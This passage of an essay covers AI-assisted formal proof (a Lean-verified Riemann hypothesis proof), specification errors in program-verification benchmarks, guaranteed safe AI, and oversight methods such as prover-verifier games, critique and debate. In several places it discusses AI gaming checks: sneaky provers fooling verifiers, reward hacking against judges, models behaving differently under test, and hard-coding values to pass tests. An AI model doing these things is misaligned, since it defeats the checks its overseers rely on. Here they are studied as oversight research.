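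Even a low error rate is also a serious problem at this length. Suppose a proof averages one fatal error per 10,000 pages, which would be remarkably good, and readers catch nine errors out of ten. The 60,000 pages would contain six fatal errors on average, and the chance that readers missed at least one would be about 45%.

A second manuscript, released within hours of Alpöge's, shows how long a prose proof can take to check. Alessandro Masullo had spent 12 years on a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, without using AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had already studied it for months, and that another year of revisions and expert review was planned before publication. After Alpöge's announcement, Conrad's colleague Ravi Vakil posted the manuscript in what he called a "hurried" notice. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge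 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready. The original schedule allowed a year for a manuscript less than a sixtieth as long as Alpöge's, though an unfinished draft is not a fair test of how quickly people can check a polished paper. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想同日迎来两份证明* (2026), people are now trying to put Masullo's argument into Lean too.

### How mathematicians responded

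Many people came to accept the result within days. On the first day, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, called it "huge news, if true" and warned that experts still had to check what the code proved. A week later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he treated the hypothesis as proved. Olle Häggström was more tentative. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (November 22, 2026), he answered "Probably", partly because experts had double-checked the Lean proof.

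Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Scott Aaronson pointed out that nobody had yet withdrawn an AI result that Lean had verified. That record is encouraging but short, and the faults found in Lean's kernel in the summer show why it was worth running so many checkers.

The strongest refusal came from the Association for Human Mathematics, which wants mathematicians to be independent of AI companies. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated the day of the release, argued that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct.

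The association was right that nobody understood the proof. But its standard of full certainty would also rule out most long human proofs, including the 940 pages Conrad had been reading. Its point about responsibility weakened the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities put their reputations behind the proof's correctness. Nobody has taken similar responsibility for explaining it, though Alpöge says he intends to write it up properly and give talks.

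De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the word "proof". They argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and that this is why they give mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. In principle, a mathematician can check every step alone. If a proof must be intelligible, then what Alpöge released is not a proof.

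But the hypothesis is true whatever we call his code, and anyone who doubts it can run a checker on the export rather than rely on testimony. De Toffoli and Duede argue more persuasively about what mathematicians should want from proofs than about what they need in order to believe a theorem.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but had not recognized this one by November 25, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Its rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, then remain in print for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Posting an archive of code on a personal website probably doesn't start the two-year wait. The rules suit proofs that become credible as people read them. For this proof, the delay is more useful for producing an explanation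 and settling who deserves credit.

### Uses that need only the truth

Many later results need to know only that the hypothesis is true. If someone has already shown that it implies a statement P, a proof of P now takes one line:

```lean
theorem consequence (P : Prop) (h : RiemannHypothesis → P)
    (rh : RiemannHypothesis) : P := h rh
```

The consequences of `rh` follow from its truth, however it was proved, so people can use them without studying Alpöge's argument. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than √x ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and now that `rh` is proved, the estimate is certain to be within 10⁵¹ of the exact number.

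The same holds for Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number is prime, which always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true for Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer who wants that guarantee needs to know exactly what Alpöge's Dirichlet theorem states, so the formal statement is worth reading even for someone with no interest in the proof.

Understanding the proof becomes important when someone wants to change the theorem. A mathematician who hopes to extend it to the L-functions of elliptic curves, which it doesn't cover, has to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions. So does anyone who wants to use the new method on a different problem, or to find out whether a simpler one would have worked. Buzzard said in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

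AI systems may be able to do some of this work before people understand the proof. They could look for the steps that fail for elliptic curves and try to replace them, and Lean could check the result. Mathematicians would then have another true theorem without an explanation. They would also depend on whoever controls the AI systems to decide what to try next. This dependence is the most serious of the association's concerns, and no proof checker addresses it.

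### Getting the ideas out

People began extracting the argument almost immediately. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, with about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. More than 98% of the original code was therefore unnecessary. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed every check by the next day, including a complete comparator run in which six kernels accepted it after five hours. That run had no sandbox because Waterloo's computers do not allow one, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The shorter proof rewrites the first, so it adds more to readability than to the evidence that the theorem is true.

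The broad strategy is now fairly clear. Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's method, which proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros as often as they occur. If the polynomial is 0 at N different points and each zero occurs m times, then Nm is at most d, which means N is at most d/m. Making the zeros repeat more often therefore gives a better bound on the number of points.

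Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one using a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift tightens the bound on how irregular the primes can be but adds to an error that grows with the square of the chain's length. For a sum over primes up to X, the best length is about √X, and the resulting bound is strong enough to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

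An outline like this is still far from a proof that a number theorist could check by reading. Rubinstein released a 164-page guide on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day, both written with the help of AI models and limited to the zeta function. He derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements in classical language but does not prove any of them outright, and he identifies what he takes from the Lean code. This is useful because a reader can follow the overall argument in prose and rely on Lean for the parts that nobody has written up.

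A slightly earlier result suggests that people can understand an AI system's proof fairly soon if it is short enough. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in part of the region where the full Riemann hypothesis forbids them. Human experts had worked through the proof within two weeks, and one called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof was released as a paper, so they had an argument to read from the start.

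Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting proofs. McBurnett quotes his hope that a result will be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Many mathematicians want to digest the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. They could learn how the proof works without first deciding whether to believe it.

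## Does the method carry over to software and engineered systems?

A computer program is a mathematical object, so Lean can check a theorem about a program just as it checks one about prime numbers. The theorem states that the program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program has to do. AI systems can now prove many such theorems. The harder problem is writing a sufficiently complete specification.

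### A sorting function that loses the list

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. Lean accepts this answer:

```lean
def cheat (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem cheat_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (cheat xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number in the list is larger than a later one. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the theorem is true even though the function is useless.

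A better specification connects the output to the input. It isn't enough to require the same length and the same set of numbers, because a function could then turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2. Each number has to appear as often in the output as in the input, which makes the output a permutation of the input:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
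```

This program meets the corrected specification:

```lean
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys

def insertionSort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => place x (insertionSort xs)
```

`place` inserts x just before the first number that is at least as large. The proof begins with a lemma that if a list is in order, `place` keeps it in order and adds exactly one x. The rest is induction on the length of the list. The program sorts the empty list correctly, and if it sorts xs correctly, the lemma shows that it also sorts xs with one more number in front. The theorem therefore covers every possible list, not just the ones someone has tested.

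Even the corrected specification leaves out speed. A function that tried every ordering until it found the right one would satisfy it, even though it might have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings for a list of 20 different numbers.

Weak specifications also turn up in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) describes a task about heaps, data structures for retrieving items in order, that asks for a function to add an item, a function to remove one, and a proof that removing all the items yields a sorted list. If nothing else is required, a heap that discards every item added to it will pass.

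### What AI systems can prove about programs

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. Each has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the output must then satisfy. For a function that removes the item at position k from a list, the precondition is that position k exists, and the postcondition is that the result is one item shorter, with the earlier items unchanged and the later ones moved up one place. The best general-purpose model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but produced a valid proof for only 4.9%.

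By December 2025 the company Harmonic had nearly finished the proof part of the benchmark. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's system proved 160 of the 189 programs correct and showed that another 23 did not meet their specifications. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* has since reported a score of 100%.

The 23 failures are surprising, because at least two people had reviewed every task and every program had passed its tests. One program picks out the k most frequent numbers in a list. Its postcondition requires equally frequent numbers to appear in the order they first occur, which the program does not guarantee. Harmonic's system found the counterexample 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, where 4 and 1 both occur twice. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a worse flaw in 12 of Verina's specifications. Most of the models it tested proved that no program could satisfy them.

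Other benchmarks require more than a proof. In what Bursuc and colleagues call "vericoding", an AI system writes both a program and its proof from a specification alone. They gathered 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. Their models' combined success rate was 82% on the Dafny tasks they used, 44% on the Verus tasks and 27% on the Lean tasks. The tasks differed between languages, so *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) provides equivalent specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description in English. The AI system must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, and then write a program and prove that it meets the reference.

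The newest of these benchmarks, in *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), starts from 159 ordinary programs in Rust, a language popular for security-critical software. People wrote specifications for the programs, and the tool Aeneas mechanically translated the programs into Lean. AI agents then had to prove that the translations met the specifications.

| Benchmark, with number of Lean tasks | What the AI system receives | What it must produce | First published score | Best later score |
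|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, proof part (189) | Program and specification | Proof or disproof | 4.9% | 100% |
| CLEVER (161) | Description | Specification, program and proofs | 0.6% | 37% |
| Vericoding (2,361) | Specification | Program and proof | 27% | |
| AlgoVeri (77) | Specification | Program and proof | 12% | |
| AutoSpec (159) | Translated program and specification | Proof | 73% | |

The scores cannot be compared across rows because the tasks, the models and the number of attempts all differ. Progress within a benchmark is easier to judge. On AutoSpec, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73% of the tasks, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 3.8% under the same limit of 100 tool calls. Opus 5.5 solved 89% of the smaller programs but only half of the larger ones. The larger programs average 289 lines of Rust, whereas commercial software often runs to millions of lines.

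AutoSpec's proofs also describe idealized programs. Aeneas cannot handle floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use for most scientific work, so Li and Wang replace them with exact rational or real numbers. In exact arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves 1. On a real computer, ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. A valid Lean proof that the program returns 1 would therefore be wrong about the software. Li and Wang acknowledge this limitation, which they accepted to keep the focus on the algorithms.

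### Half the specifications were wrong

The best score on the CLEVER benchmark, 37%, makes AI systems look much weaker than they are. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on the benchmark and found errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's developers reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

In 48 of the 80, someone had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest number in any non-empty list. The specification "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" allows any result for an empty list. The specification "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it for every input. Most of the other errors were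 misreadings of the English description.

Two of the 161 tasks depended on unsolved problems in mathematics, one of them the Collatz conjecture. In 13 tasks with sound references, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and CLEVER's scoring accepted only the one used in the reference.

Claude wrote an acceptable specification and a program that provably met it for 151 (96%) of the 157 tasks without faults in their fixed parts. This figure is less certain than CLEVER's own score because the agents judged which specifications were acceptable, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results.

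More worryingly, Claude also wrote programs and valid proofs for 34 of the tasks with faulty references. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faults. If a mistake makes a specification impossible to satisfy, the proof fails and someone investigates, but the proof usually succeeds if the mistake only weakens the specification. Bursuc and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small sample of tasks that AI models had solved, where about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

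Mathematicians make the same kinds of error when they formalize theorems, but programmers have fewer ways to catch them. Many people know what the Riemann hypothesis should mean, while the requirements for a company's billing software may be unwritten and known only to a few employees.

### The bugs in lean-zip

The compression program lean-zip shows what a proof covers in more realistic software. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little human guidance. The result passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and at any compression level.

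This theorem is useful, but on its own it has the same weakness as the first sorting specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The tests rule that out, so confidence in lean-zip depends on testing as well as proof.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude attacked the program, lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case Claude gave up early on code it believed to be correct. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software enormous numbers of strange inputs, for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

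A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to crash lean-zip. A ZIP file states the size of the compressed data inside it, and lean-zip's archive reader used that number without checking it. This file gave a size of several exabytes, so the program tried to allocate more memory than any computer has. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive reader, so the crash doesn't contradict any theorem.

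The other fault was the memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, this sum goes back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23. Any Lean program that reads files in this way would have the same fault.

A proof about a program therefore covers the properties in the theorem, for the code the theorem mentions, as long as everything underneath works as assumed. Researchers had found the same limit years earlier in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They tested it heavily and found no bugs in its verified optimization stages but some in its unverified front end.

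The test is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, and Claude credited the language for the clean result. The case still supports verification, because an attacker now has to look at the unverified parts, and developers know which parts those are.

### Trusting code that nobody reads

De Moura argues that proofs are the only defense that can keep up with AI-written software. Programmers stop reading AI code carefully once they find that it usually works, and even careful reading can miss bugs. Heartbleed, which exposed the private data of millions of people, survived two years of review in a widely used security library. Code can also easily pass tests without being correct. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and de Moura reports that it contains fixed values chosen to pass the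 tests.

He proposes that people spend their time on specifications and leave the code and proofs to AI systems. The specification doesn't depend on the AI system that wrote the code, so it also protects against a model trained to insert subtle vulnerabilities. If a specification is hard to write directly, a slow and obviously correct program can serve as one. For sorting, this could be the function that tries every ordering. An AI system would write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer. People can run the slow program on examples to see whether it does what they want, which is harder with an abstract formula.

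De Moura goes too far when he writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". The function that returns an empty list fully meets its specification without doing what was intended, and an AI system that wrote itself an easy specification would be gaming the proof in the same way.

Some specialists in formal methods reply that a proof can be as sloppy as the code it accompanies. An AI system may verify a simplified version of a complicated program and miss the bugs in the original. It may prove only that a program gives the right answer if it finishes, which is also true of a program that never finishes. People must also decide which layers of a system to verify, since a theorem about C code depends on assumptions about the compiler, and the compiler's output depends on assumptions about the chip.

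This argument is a good reason to check what a theorem covers, but it doesn't show that proofs are as weak as tests. Mechanical translation, as in AutoSpec, largely prevents the silent rewriting, and a specification can require the program to finish. With those corrections, the theorem holds for every input, an assurance that even a carefully written test suite never provides.

De Moura acknowledges that for a voting system or a medical device, the specification "encodes values, not just logic". Publishing the specification gives people something definite to disagree about, though it doesn't settle what the system should do.

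### Guaranteed safe AI

A sorting theorem needs to mention only lists. A theorem that an AI system will never damage a power grid needs to describe the grid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending verification in this way to powerful AI systems that act in the world. Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
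- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a power grid, the world model might contain the equations for the flow of electricity and a range of possible demand. The specification might require that no line ever carries more than its limit. An AI system would propose a plan for the next hour. Nobody would need to understand how the system found the plan, but the operator would use it only if the verifier could prove that it met this requirement for every level of demand in the range.

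Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't offer this much. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 hours.

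### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics doubt that anyone can write such models for physical and social systems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who expects any proof to concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had guarantees about its onboard software but not about the landing, and a faulty transistor could have ruined the mission. The specification is also a problem, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the user's life that no formula contains.

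The main reply is that a model can be incomplete and still be safe to rely on. For example, it may specify only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees, without giving the exact temperature. If that is true, anything proved from it is also true. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

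It is hard to make the model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. A model in which anything might happen is sound, but no action is provably safe in it. In an example from biology, the reply suggests declaring a virus harmless if none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, but concedes that this rule would also forbid some helpful gene therapies. Someone would still have to show that the model of how the proteins interact is right.

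A second layer of protection can make up for some errors in the model. The operator runs the AI controller alongside a simple, cautious one. The verifier has to prove only that, after the next step or two, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the cautious controller if they diverge. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. But the guarantee depends on an assumption, and engineers routinely watch for signs that an assumption has failed.

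To keep a cunning AI system from hiding something dangerous in a plan that passes the verifier, the reply also suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The specification `Sorts` has this property, because a list of numbers has just one sorted permutation. An untrusted system that must meet it can only give the right answer or refuse, so it can't do harm through its choice of answer. But most practical tasks, such as writing a report or designing a bridge, have many acceptable answers.

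Dalrymple and colleagues add that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This is their weakest reply, because an AI system could predict people well using a model that no person can read, and the proposal requires models that people can audit. They accept that a model of human behavior may not be both understandable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for every way a person might behave. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would do this for an AI system that can manipulate people. If the model allows people to respond to a message in any way, hardly any message is provably safe.

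The reply concedes that chatbots are a poor fit for the method. It recommends the method for software and for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This scope is reasonable, but it leaves out many current uses of AI.

### What people have built since

Most of the clearest progress since 2024 has been in software, where the world model can be small. Lean's June 2026 presentation describes several projects. Amazon uses a verified program to add the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in shared data. Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library as its engineers rewrite it in Rust, and one of them, Son Ho, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." With Claude's help, Ilya Sergey verified a key safety check for a programming language used in finance in 27 working days, when the work had been estimated to take five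 or six months.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not enough with the earlier work of modeling and specification. The benchmarks partly support him, since AI systems now prove most of what people ask them to prove about small programs, while many of the specifications are wrong. But AI agents also found the errors in CLEVER's specifications, as the defenders of guaranteed safe AI had hoped. Finding an error is easier when there is an English description to compare with the formula, and nobody has an equally clear description of what it means for an AI system not to harm people.

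Max Tegmark, who helped write the 2024 proposal, now leads a foundation that is working with Signal and Lean's developers to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code. If they succeed, users will have strong evidence that the code keeps messages secret from anyone outside a conversation, though the proof won't protect against user mistakes such as adding the wrong person to a group chat.

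## What can replace the checker where no formal specification exists?

Nobody can write a formal specification for good advice on interest rates, a fair reading of a clinical trial, or a promising plan for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). An AI system answers such questions in persuasive prose, and readers may miss the faults in it, as they do in informal proofs.

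Some of the properties that make a proof kernel trustworthy might still be possible for ordinary prose. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) asks for a verifier whose approval tracks the truth, that takes far less effort to run than the work it checks, and that stays reliable when someone trains a model against it. Proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games meet these conditions. The essay argues that human raters and model judges eventually fail the last one. A kernel also checks every step, so a flaw can't go unnoticed in a long argument. Researchers have proposed several ways to recover some of these properties for prose.

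### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

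Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover is rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then train a new verifier on examples that include the latest sneaky solutions, and repeat the game. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one that a sneaky prover could write. A kernel rejects every wrong proof because of its rules, but this verifier is reliable only against the kinds of wrong solution that someone has already tried.

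The human readers took no part in the training, but they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. The same training also made the sneaky prover's errors harder for people to spot, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training a model to write checkable solutions also lowers its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the checkable model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They suggest having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form. In their small experiment, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, but Kim and Lee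 did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. With a separate translator, the explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This does no harm in mathematics, where an argument's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

The larger obstacle is that the game requires problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which role the prover has played. Policy advice, for example, can't be checked against known answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many subjects with known answers might still write legibly in subjects without them, but they trained on only one subject.

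### Pointing out faults

In critique, a model looks for faults and a person confirms them. This can help because a reader who would never find the bad step in a long argument may recognize it once the model points to it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticize computer code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, but they sometimes invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

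Critics can also help with scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist confirmed a major problem that an AI review had raised and no human reviewer had. Another thought that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human reviews included points that could come only from years of experience.

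Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Evidence gives the reader something to check, as an exported proof term does.

When a critic model raises no objection, the result is much harder to interpret than when it does. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used one model to question another's answers to very difficult exam questions and pick out the reliable ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning GPT-5.5, the selected answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the rest. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were right 7.1 points less often than the rest. Haiku could challenge only what it partly understood,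 so it accepted the answers furthest beyond its ability.

### Letting two models argue

In debate, a second model argues against the critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to win a debate judged by a person. Both models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

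Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not every consideration about every destination.

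Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. Imagine a judge who can do only quick calculations, meaning ones whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. More kinds of question come within reach as the models say more:

| What happens | What makes the answer "yes" | Class of questions |
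|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | The judge's calculation says so | P |
| One model offers a solution x | Some x satisfies the judge | NP |
| A second model may object with y | Some x satisfies the judge whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The exchange continues for many rounds | Some x works against every y, with some reply to every further objection, and so on | PSPACE |

Checking a formal proof of reasonable length belongs in the second row, with the proof as x. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an astronomically long time. If both debaters played perfectly, a debate could settle any of these questions before a judge who does only quick calculations.

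Counting primes shows how. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her claim in two, and Bob picks the half that is wrong:

| Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
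| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. No judge could count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, but a debate about their number would take only 100 rounds. Bob has to know which half is wrong in every round, and the theory assumes he can find out, but for numbers that large he may have no feasible way to do so.

### What happens in real debates

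The newest experiments suggest that debate helps human judges, within limits. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one statement produced no improvement. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did best, at 65.3%. Individual judges were still wrong more than two times in five after the debate, when a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

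Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

Rhetoric can also sway a human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies or extra length, or to exploit first impressions. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debate may be less vulnerable. But training a debater to win similarly selects for persuasive tricks.

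In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. In the runs with a judge, they used the known answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic that earned reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when exact answer checking replaced the judge.

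In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favored long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge without restrictions like this one.

A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three, and in those the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. One critique brought most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. With only five pairings this is a hypothesis,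 but developers can test both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before they rely on a debate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Before most of these experiments, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found a more basic problem, which *Debate update* calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument from plausible steps, a few of them wrong, without knowing which ones. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but couldn't find the wrong steps either.

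Their simplest example is a 617-digit number known as RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but finding them is extraordinarily hard. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick a suitable number X and argue:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The same problem recurs if the debate moves to smaller ranges. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

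Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who examines 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, while a kernel would check every step. Informal mathematics has the same weakness. Simpson, for example, couldn't find the mistake behind Voevodsky's false theorem.

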